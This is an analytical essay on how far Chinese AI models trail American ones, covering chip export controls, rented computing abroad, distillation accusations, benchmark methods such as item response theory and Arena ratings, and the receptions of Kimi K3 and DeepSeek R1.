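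Renting chips was easier, because the export controls restricted where American chips could go but left Chinese companies largely free to use them in other companies' data centres abroad. According to ServerNews, a Russian technology site, an October 2026 report in the *South China Morning Post* put this rented computing power at the equivalent of one million H100s, an older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of measurement. It was expected to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The New York Times identified one such arrangement, in which a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in the Malaysian state of Johor, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

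Rented chips also helped Moonshot build Kimi K3, the model that alarmed Washington in July 2026. DW reported that K3 matched or beat Anthropic's Claude on some tests with far less computing power. But KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), citing The Information, says that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in K3's development. K3 is therefore good evidence that Moonshot uses chips efficiently, but not that it can do without American ones.

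The third input is distillation, or training a model on a stronger one's outputs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of distilling Claude through over 16 million exchanges from more than 24,000 accounts. That month OpenAI told members of Congress that it had seen signs of DeepSeek trying to distil American models "through new, obfuscated methods", Defense One (2026) reports. Google described similar activity. By September, Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million exchanges and named Alibaba and Zhipu along with Moonshot, according to 陳 (2026), in *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期*.

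Anthropic can see who is using its model, so it is in a good position to detect distillation. But it also competes with the companies it accuses, and in July it cited distillation when it urged Washington to tighten export controls (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Outsiders cannot easily check Anthropic's figures. A Chinese company that asks Claude a great many questions may be collecting training data, testing the model or just using it to write software. Three competing American companies make the same accusation, so the practice is probably real and common, though all three have a similar interest in stopping it.

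### How much distillation explains

Reuters found evidence that doesn't depend on the American companies by reviewing more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents. AsiaOne published the results in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, having a smaller OpenAI model translate them, and using the resulting 10,750 examples to further train one of Alibaba's models. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. In a February 2026 paper, university researchers and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for teams of AI agents to teach a smaller model to organise such teams.

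None of this was secret, and Reuters notes that distillation isn't illegal. Helen Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the American companies regard it as a breach of contract, because their terms forbid customers to use the outputs to build competing models. The documents show that Chinese researchers routinely learn from American models. They are much weaker evidence that the best Chinese models would be far worse otherwise, because a few thousand examples can teach a model a skill, but nobody builds a frontier model from so few.

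In the documents, Chinese officials encourage distillation as a way to get cheaper, smaller models into factories. Reuters found no document that told companies to distil American models in particular. A country can use distillation to stay close to the frontier or to spread older abilities widely at low cost. The official documents are about the second use, which fits the AI Plus plan, while Anthropic's accusations are mostly about the first.

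People who know the industry disagree about how much the first use matters. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up as far as they have. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Chan agrees, because distillation can improve a model only so far and Chinese laboratories publish innovations that American researchers recognise as genuine. Dean Ball of OpenAI told Axios, for *Kimi K3 shocked the world*, that K3 was too good for distillation to explain. The opposite claim would have suited OpenAI better, since the company had complained to Congress about distillation a few months earlier. Moonshot itself says that K3's performance came from original improvements to its architecture.

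Distillation probably saves Chinese developers much time and computing power, though it is probably not their main skill. It is most useful to companies short of chips. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to pay for one expensive answer and reuse it many times.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, propose dividing Chinese capabilities into homegrown ones and ones derived from the United States. They count chips, talent and data inside China as homegrown. The derived ones come from smuggled chips, distillation, spying and the use of American models in research. It is a useful division, but hard to apply, because the same model usually contains both. The easiest way to find out how large each part is would be to take the American part away, and in November the United States began to try.

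### The restrictions of November 2026

The Commerce Department's new rule took effect on November 19. It followed leaks about Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* cites reports that Commerce had paused its inquiry into the company after hearing from Nvidia's general counsel. The Treasury and the National Security Council then directed the writing of the rule. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security describes the rule as covering "super intelligence (SI) chips and servers" (BIS 2026), though the same processors run ordinary chatbots.

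The rule makes it much harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced American chips abroad. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send such chips to any data centre worldwide that it knows will provide Chinese companies with more computing power than a set limit, equal to about 750 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, and a foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese. Data centres that already have Chinese customers above the limit get 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. A laboratory could still run useful experiments on 750 chips, but American developers train their best models on clusters more than a hundred times that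 size.

OpenAI and Anthropic had meanwhile made their models harder to distil. The Information described the combination as a sudden threat to methods Chinese companies had long relied on (*Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access*).

Reuters soon reported delays, citing people familiar with the companies. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. One of them said that better protection against distillation was part of the reason, and that the chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot has released a major model about every six months, but it expects a year or more between releases if it loses all its overseas computing power. Its next model, Kimi K4, might then not appear until the middle of 2027. According to 陳, Moonshot has also cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia's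 newer Blackwell chips in Indonesia and rented more computing power in Europe. 陳 also says Moonshot has begun to distil models from Google and Meta because Anthropic's and OpenAI's have become harder to use.

Larger companies have had trouble too. Tencent said in November that its next model would be late, and Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly until 2028.

These reports are only suggestive about the chip rule. The rule was a week old when Reuters wrote about it, and the 90 days had hardly begun, so it can't have made Z.ai miss its November date. Most claims about its effects are still predictions. The sources are also anonymous, and AI models are often late for reasons unrelated to US policy. The reports are more informative about distillation, because that delay has already happened. If better safeguards at two American companies can delay a Chinese flagship model, then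 Z.ai depended on distillation more than the people who call it a minor factor would expect.

Several commentators have forecast how all this will affect the American lead. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, forecasts a lead of up to nine months. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, expects it to grow to nine months from between three and six. Moonshot's own estimate leads to a similar figure. If a company releases a major model every six months, its latest one is on average three months old, compared with six months if it releases one a year. Doubling the interval would therefore add about three months to its lag, provided each new model was as close to the American frontier at release as the one before. With fewer chips, it might well be further behind.

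The nine-month figure is a forecast about products, and the gap in computing power could grow much more. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement against rented chips, smuggling and sales of the H200 would raise the American advantage in 2027 from 6:1 to 12:1. If the Trump administration instead made deals and let Chinese companies rent American chips through American cloud providers, the advantage would peak at 7:1 that year and then shrink. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle somewhere between the two.

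### Chinese chips and more efficient models

The strongest objection to these forecasts is that Chinese companies are making more chips of their own. Before 2023 Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips. By 2025 Chinese chips had 41% of it, and Huawei made about half of those. Chan reports that Huawei expected to produce 750,000 of its latest Ascend chips in 2026, and that Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, planned to deliver 500,000. Each of these chips is much weaker than a current Nvidia chip, but Huawei connects hundreds of its chips into one powerful system. The system uses more electricity than an American one would, but this matters less in China because it has so much electricity.

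Chinese chipmakers still have problems with both quality and quantity. Without extreme ultraviolet machines, their factories have to make repeated passes with older ones, which ruins more chips and raises the cost of the rest. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, multiply the number of chips by the performance of each and find that Nvidia produces roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. They think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

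Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, told Bloomberg that Chinese chips could handle some inference (running a finished model for its users) but that training a frontier model needed the most advanced processors. DeepSeek, however, has already used Huawei chips for some of its training, and Sun thinks this puts it in a better position than Moonshot or Z.ai. Alibaba says it will train its next generation of models on chips made in China. If those models are competitive, the forecasts of a longer lag will look too pessimistic about China.

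By 2030, the output of Chinese chip factories could matter as much as American policy. In Rhodium's strict scenario, the American advantage that year is seventeen to one if Chinese production grows slowly and five to one if it grows quickly. The controls also make faster growth more likely, as Chan said of the earlier ones. Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) likewise reports experts saying that the November rule hurts Chinese labs now but gives Beijing more reason to build its own chips.

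More efficient methods also help Chinese developers. A standard language model compares each fragment of a text with all the fragments before it, so the computation grows much faster than the text. DeepSeek's "sparse attention" avoids most of this computation by comparing each fragment with only a selection of the earlier ones, and Z.ai has adopted the same method. Moonshot uses another technique for a similar purpose, and its model can process up to a million fragments at once. Chinese developers publish such methods, so an improvement at one company soon reaches the others. It also reaches American developers, who can apply it to several times as many chips. Efficiency can therefore make Chinese models much better without reducing the American advantage, unless American developers are slow to copy the methods or have less need of them.

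### Lack of ambition or lack of means

ChinaTalk's Believer blamed export controls for the lack of giant clusters in China, and the Skeptic blamed a lack of faith in AGI. For the leading laboratories, the events of 2026 support the Believer's explanation. Z.ai designed GLM-5.5 to be about four times the size of its existing 750-billion-parameter model, and Moonshot was ready to pay $150 million for a share of an Indonesian data centre. They have looked for computing power abroad and are now seeking it in Europe and from Chinese chipmakers. Companies content with cheap, good enough AI would probably not have made such efforts to get more computing power.

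The Skeptic's doubt about who would pay has also weakened. Axios reports that DeepSeek has raised billions, though American laboratories can raise far more. A shortage of capital is hard to separate from a shortage of chips, because investors are less willing to finance an enormous training run if the company cannot get the chips for it.

But a shortage of chips and money doesn't prove that a company is aiming for AGI. A developer that only wanted to sell subscriptions would also want a very good model, because customers compare them. Z.ai and Moonshot would probably have made the same choices whether their founders hope to build superintelligence or only to keep up with Anthropic. Their behaviour is good evidence that they want to stay near the frontier, but much weaker evidence that they want to be the first to reach any particular point beyond it.

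The Chinese government's position looks different from the developers'. It limited imports of Nvidia's H200 chip while the country's best laboratories were renting Nvidia chips abroad because they couldn't get enough at home. Whatever its reasons, it was willing to leave them short of chips.

Beijing's response to the November rule will give more evidence of its aims. Moonshot's computing power in China cannot replace what it stands to lose abroad. If Beijing wanted to reach AGI first, it would therefore have a stronger reason than before to pool some of the country's scattered chips for Moonshot, Z.ai or DeepSeek. It has no such need if it mainly wants AI in factories and hospitals. Sun expects that Chinese companies can keep spreading existing AI through domestic industry even if their frontier models fall further behind.

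## How far Chinese models trail American ones

Chinese developers have far less computing power than American ones, yet their models have stayed fairly close. Estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models from about six weeks to eight months or more behind. Chinese models gained ground during the year, but that can't explain most of the spread, because analysts' estimates of Kimi K3's lag soon after its release ranged from six weeks to six months. The analysts used different tests, and people sometimes mean different things by "the gap".

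### Two ways to count the months

Suppose a Chinese model released in July is as good as an American model from February. The backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader had the follower's current capability, is five months. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current capability. Nobody can know that in July, because it depends on when a Chinese developer matches July's best American model, which might take three months or a year.

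The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) draws this distinction in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and notes that published estimates are usually backward-looking because a forward-looking one is a forecast. The two gaps would be equal if both countries improved at the same steady rate. They differ most after the leader makes a sudden jump, which leaves the backward-looking gap unchanged but widens the forward-looking one because the follower has further to go.

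According to Epoch AI, from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models, the strongest of them Chinese, were on average four months behind the best closed ones and eight points behind on Epoch's index of capabilities. OpenAI took eight and a half months to gain about eight points, between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At that pace, a developer would need more than eight months to gain the eight points, even though the best closed models were at the open models' level only four months earlier.

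Estimating how long American developers could pause without losing their lead requires the forward-looking gap. Even that may mislead, because forecasts usually assume that American developers won't pause. tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that people planning a slowdown should ask how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down, which depends on how much Chinese developers gain from American models.

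A smaller problem with the backward-looking gap is that a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an American one, because companies release models only every few weeks or months. An analyst can measure the gap from the release of the American model scoring just below the Chinese one, from the release of the one just above it, or between smooth lines drawn through each country's best models. Scaling01 prefers the lines because they reduce the effect of chance in release dates, but admits that they can hide a real change of pace.

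### Item response theory

A model's percentage of correct answers depends on how hard the questions were, so analysts can't fairly compare an old model's score on an old test with a new model's score on a harder one. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, allows such comparisons by estimating the test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) gives the formula:

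p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that the model solves the task, θ (theta) is the model's capability and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty. The function σ turns any number into a probability, with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). A model whose capability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance is 73% if its capability is one unit higher, 88% if it is two units higher and 12% if it is two units lower.

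For the V4 evaluation, CAISI estimated each model's capability (θ) and each task's difficulty (δ) by finding the values that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. A task is rated as harder if only the strongest models solve it, so a model isn't penalized for getting a lower percentage on harder tests than its predecessors took. CAISI gave equal weight to five subjects: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

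Under this formula, a model's odds on a task, meaning its chance of success divided by its chance of failure, are e^(θ − δ). When two models try the same task, δ cancels out of the ratio of their odds, so the stronger model's odds are higher by the same factor on every task. This is the method's main weakness, because real models are uneven, and one that is brilliant at mathematics but poor at hacking still gets a single, middling score. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a slightly richer formula that also estimates how sharply each benchmark separates models of similar ability.

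### DeepSeek V4 Pro, two months behind or eight

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026. DeepSeek's published results suggest that the model was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The table shows CAISI's results for V4 Pro and GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison.

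| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (school competition mathematics) | 96% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (school competition mathematics) | 99% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school competition mathematics) | 100% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science questions) | 96% | 90% |
| FrontierScience (olympiad and research science) | 79% | 74% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 81% | 74% |
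| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 32% |

V4 has nearly caught up in the first six rows of the table, but it is more than 30 percentage points behind in the last three. DeepSeek's own report included none of those three benchmarks. Two of them use private tasks, so a developer is unlikely to have trained on the answers, even by accident. But leaked answers can't fully explain why V4 did better on the first six, because the third benchmark, CTF-Archive, draws on public challenges and V4 did just as badly there. Part of the reason may be that V4 is weaker at long tasks where a model has to plan, act and recover from mistakes.

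V4 scored 800 points on CAISI's combined scale, and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by about three, so the 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds on a given task are about 12 times V4's. In a later report, CAISI says that 400 points multiply the odds by ten, which would make GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times V4's.

The effect of twelvefold odds on the success rate depends on how often V4 already succeeds. GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time, 99% where V4 succeeds 90% of the time, and 58% where V4 succeeds 10% of the time. The twelvefold figure applies to a single task. Averages over a whole benchmark give smaller ratios, about five to one on the hacking challenges, because they include tasks that both models find easy and tasks that neither can do.

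The gap in months and the gap in points are two measures of the same lag. V4 roughly equalled GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, so the best American models gained about 460 points in eight and a half months.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which followed in June, shows a similar difference between the developer's test results and the government's. Z.ai placed its coding ability between those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would put it between three weeks and two months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates its overall capability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months old. The gap was smaller in hacking, where GLM-5.2 was about level with the four-month-old Opus 4.6. But it was well behind Opus 4.6 on PortBench, the private programming test.

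DeepSeek and Z.ai could have gotten their better results without fabricating anything, because developers naturally work on the tests they plan to report and report the ones that went well. CAISI chose its benchmarks for V4 before it saw the results, so its eight-month estimate of the gap reflects general ability better than DeepSeek's two-month estimate.

### What a gap of 2.7% means

The estimate most favorable to China comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which says the performance gap between the two countries has "effectively closed". Its evidence is that in March the top American model led the top Chinese one by only 2.7% on Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview had 1,464.

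Arena's ratings resemble chess ratings in that only the difference between two of them is meaningful. On the usual scale for such ratings, voters prefer the higher-rated model with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is the difference in points. With the American model 39 points ahead, voters would prefer its answer to the Chinese model's about 56% of the time.

That lead is narrow, but a percentage is a poor way to express it. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the 2.7% gap would fall to 1.6% without any change in the models or the votes.

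Even the 56% is a poor measure of how the models compare on the hardest work. Two models can answer an everyday question equally well when only one could break into a computer network or write a large program. Voters also often can't check a difficult answer. Stanford HAI describes 2025 research by Singh and colleagues suggesting that developers can adapt their models to Arena without making them generally better. Ordinary benchmarks have faults too. One review that Stanford HAI cites found that up to 42% of the questions in a widely used set of mathematics problems were invalid.

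Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, also reports the gap as a percentage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Chinese models were 9% behind in May and 6% behind in June, after averaging 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a new low of about 3%.

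Chinese models probably caught up somewhat over those months, since other measurements agree. But the gap between scores also shrinks when tests become too easy. If GPT-5.5 and V4 took a test that V4 passed 97% of the time, the twelvefold difference in odds would amount to less than three percentage points. The gap in scores can therefore fall from 9% to 3% without the gap in ability falling by two thirds, and there is no simple way to convert it into a lag in months.

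### Kimi K3

Before Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, American officials and executives had taken comfort in estimates that Chinese models were six to twelve months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). K3 immediately ranked first in Arena's ranking for front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see), ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5, which was five weeks old, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was one week old.

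Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agents, and scaling01 found no tests of hacking, biology, long documents or serious mathematics in the set. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes Moonshot in his newsletter *Import AI 465* as saying that K3's overall performance "still trails" Fable 5 and Sol. Clark suspected that Moonshot had tuned the model to the benchmarks and somewhat weakened its wider abilities by doing so.

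Scaling01 calculated the backward-looking gap on two indexes. On the index published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, K3 was about one and a half months behind, while the gap between trend lines through each country's best models was nearly three months. On a preliminary estimate of its ECI score, K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind, depending on which neighbouring American model one counts from, and the gap between the trend lines was about six months.

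The estimates differ mostly because the indexes contain different tests. Agent tasks and short coding problems, which are K3's strengths, make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, which Scaling01 regards as a measure of everyday usefulness. Epoch's index gives more credit for success on hard tests, and K3 did worse than the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on Epoch's set of very difficult mathematics problems. A company choosing a model to build its website can reasonably think of K3 as weeks behind, but five months is the better estimate for general ability, which matters more to the race premise.

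The estimate is still rough, because the preliminary ECI score had a 90% confidence interval from about 154 to 158. On Epoch's scores from May, the bottom of that range roughly matches GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and the top matches GPT-5.5, from April 2026. Measurement error alone could therefore put the gap anywhere from just under three months to about seven. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged the gap to be at least four months, with a median guess of six. He added that K3's published scores came from running it at maximum effort, where it typically used much more text than Fable or Sol did on similar tests.

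K3 looked much weaker at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests by the British and American institutes. In the first, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best models tested earlier.

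In the second test, models had to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The best American models achieved the most serious outcome, being able to run any code on the target, in 20 of the 41 cases on average, and K3 never did. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports overall scores of 76% for the leading American models and 32% for K3. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why K3's hacking lagged behind its other skills, since Anthropic blocks the answers that would teach hacking.

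These results compare K3 with the American models that are best at hacking. K3 trailed ordinary flagship models by less. It scored 32%, while two weeks earlier CAISI had measured 38% for Opus 4.8 and 41% for GPT-5.5 on the same benchmark. The comparison is approximate, because GLM-5.2's score differed by about three points between the two reports. The institutes also call their K3 results preliminary, and their estimate of its general hacking ability is based on a single benchmark.

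A model can match what the leaders could do a few months ago and still be far behind in ability, if the leaders have just made a large advance. This seems to have happened in hacking. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) puts GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for the open-weight models of 2025. But in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances the institute had ever seen, so the gap in ability had probably grown. UK AISI warns that its figures don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those advances.

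### Models the public cannot use

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 but gave it only to selected organisations. Its own employees had been using a version since February 24. A comparison of publicly available models leaves out Mythos and any other models that American companies withhold from the public, so it can understate the gap between the two countries' best laboratories.

Scaling01 thinks much of K3's apparent success came from Anthropic and OpenAI holding back their strongest models because of legal uncertainty about dangerous capabilities. American companies also do more thorough safety testing before release, which scaling01 guesses could add another month to the true gap. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, and outsiders know even less about those.

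Counting Mythos would hardly change the backward-looking gap, because K3 isn't near Mythos's level, but it would affect the forward-looking gap more. Scaling01 estimates that Mythos would score 161 on Epoch's index and that Chinese models, on their present trend, would reach that score in March 2027, eleven months after Mythos was announced. If Moonshot or Z.ai kept up its own faster trend, it would reach it in late December 2026, somewhat less than nine months after the announcement.

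The December dates now look optimistic, given the delays that Reuters reported at both companies. Alibaba or DeepSeek could still get there first.

These withheld models matter for the race premise because an intelligence explosion would start inside a laboratory, and rankings of public chatbots reveal little about work there. K3 has some of the relevant skills. Scaling01 places it level with Fable 5 at the frontier in writing the low-level code that makes chips run AI efficiently. Clark reports that K3 also designed a chip for a very small model in a single 48-hour run, though he notes Moonshot doesn't say it used any of this work to train K3.

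### Whose measurements to trust

CAISI's place in the government is a reason to treat its findings with some caution. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes the export controls on chips. According to NIST, the standards agency that houses it, Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and CAISI is a key part of NIST's effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". An agency with that job might be glad to find Chinese models well behind. But officials who want more money or stricter controls would have a stronger case if Chinese models were catching up, so it isn't obvious which result CAISI would be under pressure to find.

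Because CAISI chose the benchmarks in advance, it couldn't drop a test on which V4 did well. But it could still have favoured the kinds of test on which Chinese models usually do badly, and it had some idea which those were. In late 2025, CAISI (2025) found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 on one mathematics competition but trailed older American models at hacking and software engineering. Outsiders also can't check PortBench, because its tasks are kept private to stop developers from training on them.

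Other evidence suggests that CAISI's figures are roughly right. It reproduced some of the Chinese developers' own results to check that it was running their models properly, and it has reported results favorable to China, such as GLM-5.2's four-month gap in hacking. Sources with no connection to the US government get similar numbers, with Epoch AI's average and scaling01's estimate for K3 both within about three months of CAISI's eight months. UK AISI says its set-up probably slightly underestimates open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them, so the true gap in hacking may be a little smaller than it reports.

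Chinese estimates deserve the same caution. China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, quotes Zhang Yaqin, founder of an AI institute at Tsinghua University, as saying that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek and is now only two to three months behind. He doesn't say how he measured either gap. But the newspaper also quotes Yu Xiaohui, former head of a government research academy, as saying that Chinese models were still weaker at demanding reasoning and at using tools, which agrees with what CAISI found in V4.

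### What the gap says about closeness and aim

Epoch AI has the longest record, covering 2023 to December 2025. Over that period, every model at the frontier was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. The 2026 estimates of four to eight months for general ability are at the lower end of that range. CAISI's estimate fell from eight months for V4 to six for GLM-5.2, and Epoch's and UK AISI's figures for open-weight models are also low. These groups use different tests, so the gap has probably narrowed.

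China is thus close to the United States in publicly available AI, though it has not caught up. Google trailed the best Chinese models on the Artificial Analysis index in July, so nearly all of the American lead came from two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. If both had setbacks, China could appear to catch up without making any new advances.

A shorter gap in months doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gap in ability, because AI now improves faster. Mowshowitz remarks that K3 is fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models were, but "the months are denser now". The measurements also predate the American restrictions of November 2026, so they can't test forecasts such as Ahmed's prediction of a nine-month lead.

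Whether a six-month gap is close enough to matter depends on what the leader stands to gain. It is very close for companies selling AI, since many customers would accept the quality of six months ago at a fraction of the price. UK AISI estimated that one of its simulated network attacks cost about $85 with either of two older Claude models and $1.19 with V4 Pro. But if an intelligence explosion could turn a lead of a few months into lasting dominance, a rival six months behind would arrive too late unless the leader slowed down or the rival stole its model. People who believe this could happen therefore have less reason than others to call China close, except when they are arguing about a pause.

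These numbers can't show that China is trying to be first. A company that wanted to overtake OpenAI but had few chips would probably be several months behind. So would a fast follower that was content to let the Americans do the expensive research, or a company that wanted only to sell cheap software agents. A steady gap of about seven months over three years is consistent with all three. A wider gap wouldn't prove a lack of ambition either, because a chip shortage could also cause it.

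If Chinese models took the lead and kept it, following American models would no longer explain their progress, and it would be harder to believe that their developers didn't mind coming second. Even then, the test scores would be evidence about companies such as Moonshot or DeepSeek, not about the aims of the Chinese government, which doesn't train the models.

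## How DeepSeek and Kimi K3 changed American views of China

The measured gap between Chinese and American models has narrowed slowly, but American opinion about it changed mostly in two jumps, after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Both models provided some evidence of how close China was. Many Americans also drew conclusions about what China wanted, although the models provided very little evidence of that.

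### From DeepSeek's early papers to the crash of January 2025

DeepSeek had published most of the ideas behind R1 before most Americans had heard of the company. *Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2025), a comparison of several chatbots, traces DeepSeek's low costs to its earlier work on the mixture-of-experts design, in which it split the "experts" inside a model into smaller, more specialised units so that fewer of them repeated the same computation. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), DeepSeek's V2 model had already used this design and a method that makes the finished model cheaper to run. DeepSeek used both again in V3, released in late December 2024, which has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion of them for each fragment of text.

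In his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, written that January, Amodei called V3 "the real innovation" and said it should have caught people's attention a month earlier. R1, released on January 20, is V3 with a second stage of training that teaches it to reason at length before it answers. OpenAI had released the first well-known model of this kind, o1-preview, the previous September.

DeepSeek explained its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The researchers gave the V3 base model problems with checkable answers, had it write 16 answers to each, and scored every answer, mainly on whether it was correct. They then compared each score with the others in its group:

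A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the score of one answer, and A determines how much training raises or lowers the probability of similar answers. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and score 1 while the others score 0, A is about +1.7 for each correct answer and −0.6 for each wrong one. The model gradually shifts towards the kinds of reasoning that produce correct answers, without written solutions to copy. Training an early version this way raised its score on a mathematics competition for American high school students from 15.6% to 77.9%. The final R1, which also learned from written examples, roughly matched OpenAI's o1 at mathematics and competitive programming.

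Markets reacted a week later, on January 27, when Nvidia's shares fell by 16.86%. The company lost $589 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss by any company, according to Investing.com's *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). Fortune (2025) put the loss across American stocks at over $1 trillion. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", as quoted in The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’* (2026). Within days Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, repeated the comparison on the Senate floor.

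The crash doesn't fit well with the Sputnik comparison. Investors sold Nvidia because they feared that efficient models would reduce demand for its chips. If they had expected the United States and China to start spending on AI as fast as they could, they should have valued Nvidia more highly. The size of the crash is therefore poor evidence that investors believed in a race.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

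Much of the shock came from DeepSeek's estimate, in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), that training V3 cost $5.576 million. DeepSeek multiplied the hours its H800 chips spent on the final training run by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour. The H800 is a weaker Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. In September 2025, DeepSeek published an estimate for R1 in *Nature*, calculated the same way.

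| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: learning to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final adjustments | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: early version (R1-Zero) | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating written examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: final version | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

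The table leaves out nearly everything else a company needs to train a model. DeepSeek stated that the V3 figure excludes earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes salaries and the price of the chips. The table also omits DeepSeek's first experiments for R1, which used a smaller model and older A100 chips. *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on an open American model, describes how much work such figures can leave out. The model's developers had to run many experiments to find good settings for the reasoning stage, and they lost days when their computers became unstable.

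Journalists reported at the time that DeepSeek had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H800. Amodei could not confirm this, but he estimated that so many chips would have cost around $1 billion. V3's final training run used 2,048 chips, about 4% of the reported total, for less than two months.

The $5.6 million figure is still believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) checks it against standard formulas for training costs, which predict about 2.5 million chip hours for a model like V3, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. V3's training costs therefore fit the same formulas as other companies' models.

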